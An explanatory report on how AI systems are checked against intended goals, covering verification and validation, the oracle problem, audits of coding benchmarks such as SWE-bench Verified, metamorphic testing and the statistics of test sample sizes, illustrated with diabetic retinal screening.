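# Input-output tests, stress tests and drift evaluations: how AI systems are checked against their intended goals

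## What does it mean to check an AI system against its intended goals?

Checking an AI system against its intended goals means gathering evidence about whether the system, in use, does what the people responsible for it want. Developers do this before they release a system, buyers before they pay for one, and regulators before they allow one onto the market. The practice comes from software engineering, and much of its vocabulary (testing, verification, validation) is older than machine learning. The main methods are input-output tests, stress tests and, after release, drift evaluations. Assurance is the continuing process of collecting and judging their results.

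### From goal to decision

Suppose a clinic photographs the retinas of people with diabetes, because the disease can damage the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) long before the patient notices anything. A model sorts each photograph into "refer to an eye specialist" or "no referral". The goal of the health service that runs the clinic is to refer every patient who has sight-threatening disease.

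Nobody can test that sentence as it stands. The health service has to turn it into a requirement, a measurable statement of what the system must do. It decides that the model must flag at least 90% of diseased eyes, meaning eyes with damage that specialist graders would call sight-threatening. This requirement is weaker than the goal because it allows the model to miss ten in every hundred diseased eyes. The only sure way to miss nobody is to flag every photograph, which would make the model useless. *Beyond the Model*, a comparison of decision strategies for retinal screening, estimates that a high detection rate leads to hundreds or thousands of needless referrals in a typical mass screening campaign. The requirement also differs from the goal because it counts eyes rather than people. A patient with two diseased eyes reaches the specialist if the model flags either one.

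The next step is measurement. The developer trains the model on photographs that graders have already labelled, which are called the training data. A model can do well on those photographs by memorising their peculiarities, so the developer estimates its performance only on a held-out test set of labelled photographs that were not used in training. Suppose the test set contains photographs of 1,000 eyes, with the following results.

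| | Model flags the eye | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes that the model flags, here 92 of 100, or 92%. Specificity is the share of healthy eyes that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. The 90 healthy eyes that it does flag are false alarms. The model meets the requirement on this sample.

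Whether it will do so in the clinic depends on the conditions of use, meaning the mix of inputs, users and surroundings it meets there. If only 30 eyes in 1,000 are diseased, the same sensitivity and specificity give about 28 correct referrals and 97 false alarms. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged eyes would then be diseased, compared with half of those flagged in the test set. The quality of the photographs can also differ. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), by Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, describes a health centre in Punjab where human graders judged the photographs of 50 eyes unreadable. Cataracts clouded 21 of those eyes, and the software accepted all 21 as readable. The American rule for retinal diagnostic software, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, requires clinical testing under "anticipated conditions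 of use" and data on how much results vary with the operator and the camera.

The last step is a decision, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy (the retinal damage described above) without a doctor reading the images. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the agency's summary. The study's thresholds were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements rather than medical considerations alone. The company enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where operators who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre graded separate, more detailed images of the same patients. The system flagged 173 of 198 patients with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and its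 specificity was 89.5%.

Those percentages exclude 73 of the 892 participants who completed the procedures, because the reading centre could not grade their images or the system gave no proper result. The device carries a warning that patients without a result should be retested at once or referred. This instruction protects the intended goal in cases that the measured sensitivity does not cover. The FDA also limited its authorisation to one camera model and to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which keeps the permitted use close to the study's conditions.

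### Verification and validation

An AI system can meet its requirements even if they are the wrong ones. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a standard on AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the established terms "verification" and "validation" to separate two kinds of check. In verification, evaluators check that a system meets the requirements its builders worked to, while in validation they check that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Evaluators need only the specification for verification, but for validation they must also know who will use the system, where, and for what.

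Suppose a second team copies the 90% requirement but counts any retinopathy, however mild, as disease. Its test set has 100 diseased eyes by that definition: 80 with mild damage and 20 with damage that threatens sight. The model flags 78 of the mild cases and 14 of the serious ones, or 92 out of 100, so the system passes verification. But it fails validation, because it misses six of the 20 eyes that the health service set out to catch. A larger or cleaner test of the same kind would only confirm the 92%, so somebody has to compare the requirement with the goal to find the problem.

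The opposite mismatch can also occur. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* evaluates DAIRET, a screening tool that caught only 59.5% of retinopathy of any grade. It would fail badly under the second team's definition. The paper points out that mild disease does not immediately threaten sight and that annual screening gives a later chance to catch it if it progresses. This is a fair argument about the requirement, but the study measured only accuracy, not what happened to the patients.

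In the Punjab study, Duggal and colleagues compared three commercial algorithms only on whether they detected retinopathy, because the products did not grade its stages or macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) consistently. They then asked the maker of the best one to train it on stages and oedema too. At the health centre, the retrained system recognised only 26.5% of the eyes with oedema. Some of the eyes it missed may have been referred anyway for retinopathy; sensitivity for referable disease as a whole was 78.9%. The team later reached 28 of the 64 referred patients by telephone. Only 9 of them had acted on the advice, and 5 of those had gone to facilities without eye care. Eleven said they had not gone because of the harvest.

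Requirements about flagged eyes don't cover whether patients attend their referral, but the design of a screening service can address this. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral when staff gave them the AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% when they waited for human grading.

The terms are not used consistently. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) adopts a definition of validation as checking whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is close to what NIST calls verification. Machine-learning developers often say "validation" when they mean tuning a model during development. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asks companies not to use the word that way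 in their submissions and reserves it for objective evidence that a device consistently fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. A buyer who sees "validated" in a brochure has reason to ask which meaning applies.

### Why a learned model has no full specification

A payroll program has a specification that fixes the correct deduction for a given salary and tax code, so a tester can work out the deduction and compare it with the program's output. Programmers have also written rules by hand for classifying retinal photographs, and Scottish diabetic eye screening has used software based on such rules for more than a decade.

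A learned model is built differently. The developer supplies labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs largely match the labels. Developers use examples because no one can write down which arrangements of pixels indicate a diseased eye. The written requirements are a required rate over many eyes, labels for particular photographs, and some limits on cameras and patients. These don't determine the right output for a new photograph, so testers need another source for it, such as a grader, a panel or a later examination. They call this source the test oracle.

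One wrong deduction is enough to show a fault in the payroll program, but one missed eye does not show a fault in a model that must flag 90% of them. Nor do a hundred correct outputs prove that the model meets that requirement. NIST therefore tells evaluators to expect many AI evaluations to show tendencies and likelihoods, and acknowledges that some objectives cannot be turned into testable criteria.

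The translation takes judgement even where it is possible. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Verification of the learned model*, treat it as a separate activity called requirement encoding. They say it needs knowledge of the field of application, because much of the intent behind a requirement stays implicit. In their example of a self-driving car, showing that the vision model tolerates changes in the weather is more meaningful than showing that it tolerates changes in image contrast.

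### The three methods, and two alternatives

An input-output test checks whether a system meets its requirement on a chosen set of inputs, usually ones like those it will receive in use. Testers feed in the inputs and compare the outputs with a standard of correctness. They don't need to see inside the system, so outsiders can run the test. The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation* describes such a test in London, led by Alicja Rudnicka and Adnan Tufail. The team invited 25 companies whose retinal software carried the CE mark, the European sign of conformity, and eight accepted. It ran their algorithms on 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits, without giving vendors access to the patient data or the reference grades. Detection rates ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, so a 90% threshold would have excluded at least one product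 despite its CE mark. The team did not test software from the other 17 companies, so how it would have performed is unknown.

A stress test checks whether performance holds up when conditions are difficult or unfamiliar. For the retinal model, that could mean blurred photographs, cataracts or a camera absent from the training data. NIST calls this quality contextual robustness, the ability to maintain performance across a variety of real circumstances. Ordinary tests can easily miss it. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* criticizes many studies of retinal software for using high-quality image sets and overlooking the missing and poor photographs of daily practice. Because the tester picks inputs for their difficulty, a stress-test score does not estimate everyday performance. A model that flags 70% of diseased eyes in blurred photographs may still flag 92% overall.

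An operator runs a drift evaluation to find out whether a system that met its requirement at release still meets it. Drift is a change in the inputs (the clinic replaces its camera), in the right answers (graders adopt a new definition of disease) or in the system itself (the supplier updates the model). The operator repeats a measurement at intervals and compares it with a baseline of results and input statistics recorded earlier. The FDA warns that changes in the equipment or systems that supply a device's inputs can affect its performance without users noticing, which is the main reason to measure on a schedule rather than wait for complaints.

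In all three methods, people run the system and observe its outputs. They could instead inspect its internals, studying the model's numbers and intermediate calculations to learn how it produces an output. An inspector might discover that the retinal model responds to a mark left by one hospital's camera and hardly at all to blood vessels. Tests would not reveal this fault if every test photograph had the same mark. However, inspection does not measure how often the model misses disease.

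Formal proof offers more certainty than testing but applies more narrowly. Ashmore and colleagues describe it as the use of mathematics to show beyond dispute that a model satisfies a formally stated property, often with a counterexample where the property fails. A proof covers every input in a defined set, including untested ones. NIST considers this "not generally achievable" for large models. Besides the models' size, a further difficulty is that the property must be stated mathematically before anyone can prove it. This is possible for the property that no pixel change below a given size alters the output for a particular photograph, but "flags every diseased eye" would require a formula for a diseased eye, and developers train a model because they don't have one.

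### How official guidance frames the work

American agencies group these activities under the label TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). NIST treats evaluation as the broadest term. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular aims, and testing is one way to carry them out, as are interviews and user surveys. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA wants AI evaluators to work within the TEVV practice that software engineers have built up over four decades. That seems right for planning and record-keeping, but it does not supply the specification that a learned model lacks.

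On 7 August 2026 NIST published a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which is open for comment until 6 October. An organisation that follows it builds its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", rather than working through a standard list of tests. The assessment is made up of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, the components tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, synthesize and interrogate. For the retinal model, the health service would first state its goal, then define a diseased eye and build the test set, then run the model, and finally decide what it can conclude from the 92% result. Marks, a risk consultant, notes that the draft uses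 Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target, and he argues that managers who see a passing score should ask exactly what passed.

An older document, *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, describes evaluation as the validation of a seller's claim that a system performs as stated, within its stated limitations. Evaluators can often answer with a yes or a no, and consumer protection law already provides remedies against false claims. NTIA distinguishes this from evaluation against criteria that are independent of the seller's claims. Despite the name, claim validation is nearer to verification in NIST's sense, because the evaluator uses the claim as the standard. If the second team advertised its model as flagging 90% of eyes with any retinopathy,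 an evaluator could truthfully confirm the claim. The evaluator would find the six sight-threatening cases that the model missed only by applying the health service's own definition of disease.

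## How does an input-output test work, and what decides whether an output is right?

An input-output test is straightforward for the retinal model, because specialists have already labelled the photographs. For a chatbot or a coding agent, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as a right output.

### From chosen inputs to a verdict

Official advice on the procedure is recent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in *Best Practice*, which is meant for outside evaluators.

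The evaluator first writes down what the test should measure, then chooses inputs. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends inputs that represent the system's purpose, cover the relevant topics and kinds of failure, and imitate real use. A system that writes medical notes should therefore get summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. The retinal model should get both good and poor photographs from the clinic's own cameras, and enough of them to keep sampling error small.

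Next the evaluator sets the configuration. The retinal model gives each photograph a score and flags the eye if the score is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Language models have more settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning, and the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. The International Network wants evaluators to record all of these, along with the model version and provider, because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

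An evaluator who tries ten cut-offs on the test photographs and reports the best result has fitted the model to those photographs. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. The tuning share can be smaller if the collection is very large.

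The evaluator then runs the system, first on a few items to find bugs and then on the whole set, and keeps complete logs. If the system is a language model, the evaluator needs to run each item several times, because outputs can vary even at temperature zero, for instance when the provider processes requests in batches.

How the evaluator combines the attempts affects what the score means. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts and the evaluator runs it three times independently. The chance that at least one answer is correct is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The chance is about 65% that most are correct and about 22% that all three are. A programmer who can check three suggestions and discard the bad ones may care about the 94% figure, but a clinic that acts on every output cannot use it.

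Finally, the evaluator compares the result with a threshold. Under *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the British public sector, teams document their target values in the planning phase. Otherwise, the health service could see a sensitivity of 88%, then set the threshold at 85% and call the result a pass. Where nobody can justify an absolute figure, Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with an earlier version, human performance or similar systems. It also recommends naming failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur. The health service might decide that the software must never return "no referral" for a photograph in which no retina is visible. One such output would then require a repair and a new test, even if the software flagged 99% of diseased eyes.

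### A bare model and a whole system

Users rarely use a model on its own. A product may add retrieval (a search step that supplies the model with documents), filters on inputs and outputs, a memory of earlier conversations, and tools that let the model act on other software. These parts change what can go wrong. In Singapore AISI's examples, a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy. An agent, which takes actions through tools, might pay the wrong refund or report a payment it never made.

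The retinal model shows how far the two kinds of result can differ. Suppose the clinic's software first checks whether each photograph is readable, and rejects the photographs of ten of the 100 diseased eyes. The model flags 83 of the other 90, so a test of the model alone still gives 92%. If the clinic sends the patients with rejected photographs home, the whole system catches 83 of the 100 diseased eyes and misses the 90% requirement. If the clinic refers those patients to a specialist instead, the system catches 93 with the same model.

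The evaluator has to test the system as a user would use it, with the same filters, tools and stored history, but in an isolated copy so that a test refund does not take money from a real account. The evaluator may also need to check the steps an agent took, not only the result. If a bank requires an identity check before every transfer, for example, the order of the steps is part of the requirement. When several sequences of steps can be correct, as in updating a file, it makes more sense to check the file's final contents.

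The results of system tests are hard to compare across products. Evaluators also cannot tell from a failure alone which component caused it, so they test the components separately as well. A benchmark score for the model alone can help a buyer shortlist models, but it is weak evidence that a product built on one of them is ready for release. The British public-sector framework uses "testing" only for the whole system and "evaluation" only for the model, so its "evaluation" is narrower than NIST's.

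### The oracle problem

Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of deciding whether an output is correct. The problem is older than machine learning, but it is normal for learned models. It also affects conventional programs, such as one that simulates next century's climate, because nobody can look up the right answer.

Any oracle can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. If *p* is the true share of right outputs, *a* the share of wrong outputs that the oracle accepts, and *r* the share of right outputs that it rejects, then

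measured pass rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If an oracle, the check that decides whether an output is right, accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones, a system that is right 70% of the time gets a measured rate of 72.5%, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 87.5%. The measured rate is too high for the weaker system and too low for the stronger one, so the measured gap is 15 points instead of 20. As systems improve, wrongly rejected outputs make up a growing share of the measured failures.

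The simplest oracle, or way of deciding whether an output is right, is a reference answer, such as a specialist's label for an eye photograph or the marked option in a multiple-choice question. References can be wrong, and graders disagree about borderline photographs. References also work badly for free text, where many different answers may be right. Automatic measures of word overlap are quick to compute, but they can rate "refer the patient" and "do not refer the patient" as similar because the two share most of their words.

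### Executable checks and the SWE-bench audits

When the output is computer code, the evaluator can run it. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses reported problems that human programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the patch counts as correct if it passes two sets of hidden tests. Tests that failed on the old code must now pass, which indicates that the patch solves the problem. Tests that passed before must still pass, which indicates that the patch has broken nothing else.

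Some of the original SWE-bench tests had little to do with the problem as described, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers came to use this smaller set as a standard measure of coding ability.

The review missed some faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type annotations, but its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the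 task description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, the description of a task from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI had picked because a strong model found them hard, and it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that failed only those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in the tests. Another reason OpenAI stopped reporting the score was that models had been exposed to the tasks in training.

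OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Besides overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the auditors found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. According to OpenAI, these problems arise because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussion with colleagues, and never meant them to judge every possible solution.

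### What human reviewers accept

Tests of behaviour also leave out much of what a software project needs. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In one comparison, *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human programmers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and judged none of them acceptable as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty or missing documentation, and one had a defect in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a submission acceptable, compared with 1.3 hours for the original programmer to do the whole task. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers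 did not maintain either project.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) removes the second weakness. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three of the SWE-bench projects without knowing whether a human or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this correction, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

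The 68% shows how noisy human judgement can be, even among experts working on their own projects. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance, so they were more consistent than the 68% suggests. They also worked without the automatic checks they would normally see. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since a human programmer would have received comments and tried again. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

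METR's result on wrong rejections looks very different from OpenAI's. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. Part of the difference comes from the samples, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. The standards also differ, because a patch that fails a narrow test may solve the problem but still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. A sample of 27 tasks is too small to establish the rate.

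### Model graders

Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable option, but human evaluation is slow and expensive. Evaluators with thousands of free-text answers to mark therefore often give them to a second language model, along with a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. This model can accept an unexpected wording that a fixed rule would reject. However, it can also mark the same answer differently on different runs, and may share the biases of the system under test.

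The International Network advises evaluators to check a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The agreement rate alone can be misleading. If people would pass 90 of 100 answers, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but detects none of the 10 bad answers. Evaluators learn more by counting separately how many good answers the grader rejects and how many bad ones it accepts.

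The same human-marked sample can correct the grader's score. Suppose a grader passes 72% of 1,000 answers, and people mark 100 of them chosen at random. On those 100, the grader passes 75 and the people pass 70. The evaluator subtracts the five-point difference and reports 67%, with a margin of error that reflects the size of the human sample. This method, called prediction-powered inference, corrects the average but not the marks of individual answers.

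OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro directly compared models with people, although they were inspecting test tasks rather than marking answers. An automatic filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final judgement, finding 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, and their judgements put the number at 249. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the kinds of fault that the agent-led review had identified. The engineers were much more likely to report tests that checked too little, naming this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review.

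That last difference matters for anyone who relies on a model grader, because a missing check is harder to notice than a faulty one. The 74% may also be too high, because the engineers, after forming their own view, could read the automatic analysis before they assigned a label.

### FrontierCode: several oracles at once

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, designed a benchmark around the maintainer's decision to accept or reject a solution. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the criteria for acceptance. Ordinary tests check the code's behaviour. The evaluators also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail to count as meaningful. Fixed limits catch changes to unrelated files, and a model grader judges qualities such as readability. If a correct solution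 uses an unexpected function name, another model adapts the tests to it, which addresses the fault in the `get_annotation` task. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero.

Task writers also test the oracle, the criteria that decide whether an output is right. Each writer submits a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it passes, then a valid but unusual one to see whether it is rejected. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they apply the figure to wrong acceptances in one place and to both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections in another.

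Their own example shows that a strict criterion can remain debatable. The task was to add a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The user would see the same text, yet the solution fails an essential criterion, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer may well insist that the function print every line, but someone who needed a working program right away might not.

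Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has 43% more essential criteria and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should fix it in both places. All eight models Cognition compared scored lower than on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from about 10 points to 28. The new tasks are also larger, so stricter grading does not account for the whole fall. While preparing the tasks, Cognition found a security hole in one project's accepted code, which would otherwise have served as the reference solution.

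Combining oracles in this way addresses the main faults that OpenAI and METR found. But Cognition has a commercial interest in how coding agents compare. It also planned to keep the first version's tasks private so that models could not train on them, which would prevent outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench Verified.

### Metamorphic tests

Testers can sometimes find errors without knowing the right output for any input. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed this method, called metamorphic testing, for ordinary software in 1998. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. The rule that connects the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 0.7 still knows that it equals the sine of π − 0.7, so if a program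 gives values that differ by more than rounding error, it has a fault.

For the retinal model, one relation is that a mirrored photograph should keep its grade. A right eye seen in a mirror looks much like a left eye, and damage that threatens sight in one threatens it in the other. The tester flips each of the 1,000 test photographs from left to right and runs the model on both versions. If the software also receives a note saying which eye is shown, the tester has to change the note too, or the test would measure how the software responds to a note that contradicts the photograph.

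Suppose the model changes its decision for 30 eyes, flagging 18 only in the original image and 12 only in the mirrored one. Both images of an eye have the same correct grade, so for each of these eyes exactly one of the two decisions is wrong. The tester has found 30 errors without using any labels. Specialists can then examine those 30 eyes instead of all 1,000 to see which errors would have caused a patient to miss a needed referral.

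The other 970 pairs prove much less, because the model may be wrong about both versions. A model that flagged every photograph would pass the test. Developers often add mirrored copies to the training data, which makes this relation easy to satisfy. A tester would therefore want other relations too, such as a slight change in brightness. Each relation needs a medical justification. A slightly darker photograph should keep its grade, but a photograph can become too dark for anyone to grade.

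Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues brought similar ideas to language software in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a method called CheckList. Testers list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation or names, and write small tests for each. Some tests have known answers. Others are metamorphic, which means they change an input in a way that should either leave the output the same or move it in a known direction. CheckList predates today's chatbots, but its tests are easy to apply to them.

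A tester can check a shop chatbot that decides on refunds by changing one detail of a request and comparing the two decisions. Suppose Priya bought a kettle on 3 March and asked for a refund on 20 March. If the tester changes only the name, to Paul, the decision should stay the same. If the tester instead changes the request date to 20 April, a refusal should never become a refund, provided the policy has a single deadline. The tester can check this without knowing how many days the shop allows.

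The wording of the chatbot's replies will vary, so the tester has it end each one with "refund" or "no refund" and compares only those endings. The decision may also vary by chance, so the tester sends each request repeatedly. Suppose the chatbot grants Priya's refund in 19 of 20 runs, and in 18 of 20 when the tester repeats the same set of runs, but grants Paul's in only 12 of 20. The drop for Paul is much larger than the difference between Priya's two sets, which suggests that the name affects the decision. With only 20 runs in each set, the tester should repeat the comparison with other names and purchases before reporting a fault.

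## How many test cases are enough?

When the clinic refers every patient whose photograph is unreadable, the whole retinal system catches 93 of the 100 diseased eyes in the test set. The health service requires 90%. Whether 93 is good enough depends on how much the result might vary with another 100 diseased eyes.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

The pass rate on a test set is an estimate of the rate over all the cases the system will meet, and another sample would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent cases,

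standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error for 93 out of 100 is about 2.6 percentage points. Testers usually go 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate and call the resulting range a 95% confidence interval. The 95% means that if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

For a score of 93 out of 100, the simple formula gives a range of 88% to 98%, which is slightly too optimistic. A system with a true rate of 87% has a larger standard error (3.4 points) than one with a true rate of 93%, so it is more likely to score 93 by luck than the formula implies. Wilson's method allows for this and gives about 86% to 97%. That range includes rates above the required 90% and rates well below it, so the test has not yet shown whether the system meets the requirement.

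Testing more eyes would narrow the interval, but because *n* is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases. With 372 out of 400, again 93%, the interval runs from just over 90% to about 95%, and the health service could accept the system. But a system with a true rate of exactly 93% would do at least that well in only about half of such tests. A developer who wants an 80% chance of passing needs about 700 diseased eyes. If 30 eyes in 1,000 are diseased, that means photographing about 23,000 eyes, which is why test sets often contain a larger share of diseased eyes than the clinic sees.

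The IDx-DR screening system flagged 173 of 198 diseased patients in its trial. The same calculation gives a Wilson interval of about 82% to 91%, so the estimate was above the 85% threshold but the lower end of the interval was below it.

All this assumes that the cases are independent. If the 100 diseased eyes belong to only 50 patients, a cataract or an unusual retina may cause the model to miss the disease in both of a patient's eyes. If the correlation between the two results is 0.5, the variance of the estimate is 1.5 times as large, so the 100 eyes provide about as much information as 67 independent ones.

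The interval accounts only for sampling error. Ten thousand photographs from a research hospital with a better camera than the clinic's would give a very narrow interval around the wrong figure. The tester also has to fix the number of cases beforehand. Someone who recalculates after every photograph and stops when the interval looks good will pass too many bad systems. Operators who watch live results therefore need sequential tests, which account for repeated checks.

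### When a test finds no failures

If a system passes every case, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong even after ten thousand cases. The tester can instead ask how high the failure rate could be before a run with no failures became surprising. With a failure rate *f*, the chance of *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

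By this rule, a test with no failures establishes little about a heavily used system. The last column below gives figures for a hypothetical chatbot that handles a million requests a day.

| Independent cases, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

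These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower. A test of 300 cases just gives no grounds for assuming so.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A tester who planned 3,000 cases to establish a bound of 0.1% and sees one failure has to extend the test to roughly 4,700 cases with no second failure. If the developer repairs the fault instead, the tester has to start the count again, because the repaired system is a different one and the case that revealed the fault is no longer a fair test of the system.

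Larger tests also need a more accurate oracle. An oracle that wrongly rejects one right output in 10,000 would report about 300 false failures in three million cases, and somebody would have to examine each one. The tester can't reach three million cases by rewording ten requests 300,000 times each, because if the system handles all versions of a request the same way, the test contains closer to ten cases.

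### Variation between questions and between runs

Language models make it even harder to decide how many test cases are enough, because their answers vary between runs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes evaluation data as having several levels, with repeated attempts grouped within questions and questions grouped within subjects. Analysts who ignore these levels can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

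Two hypothetical models both score 70% on 100 questions. The steady model answers the same 70 questions correctly on every run and gets the other 30 wrong. The erratic model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. After one run per question, the two models are indistinguishable, and both scores have a standard error of 4.6 points.

Now the evaluator runs every question ten times. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each,

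standard error = √(*Q*/*n* + *R*/(*nk*)),

where *Q* is the variance between questions in their true success rates and *R* is the average variance between runs of the same question. For the erratic model all the variance is in *R*, so ten runs reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. For the steady model all of it is in *Q*, and the extra runs change nothing: the standard error is still 4.6 points, and only new questions would reduce it. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent cases would report 1.4 points for both, which is less than a third of the correct figure for the steady model.

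That figure is correct only if the evaluator wants to know about questions beyond the 100. On those 100 questions, the steady model's score is 70% with no uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as NIST AI 800-3, calls performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set generalised accuracy. In the formula above, only the *R* term applies to benchmark accuracy, while both terms apply to generalised accuracy.

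Evaluators often report one average without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, points out that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. So one model can be better on a particular list of questions without good evidence that it would be better on the next list, which is what buyers almost always care about. Even generalised accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark, and a buyer's own questions may be quite different.

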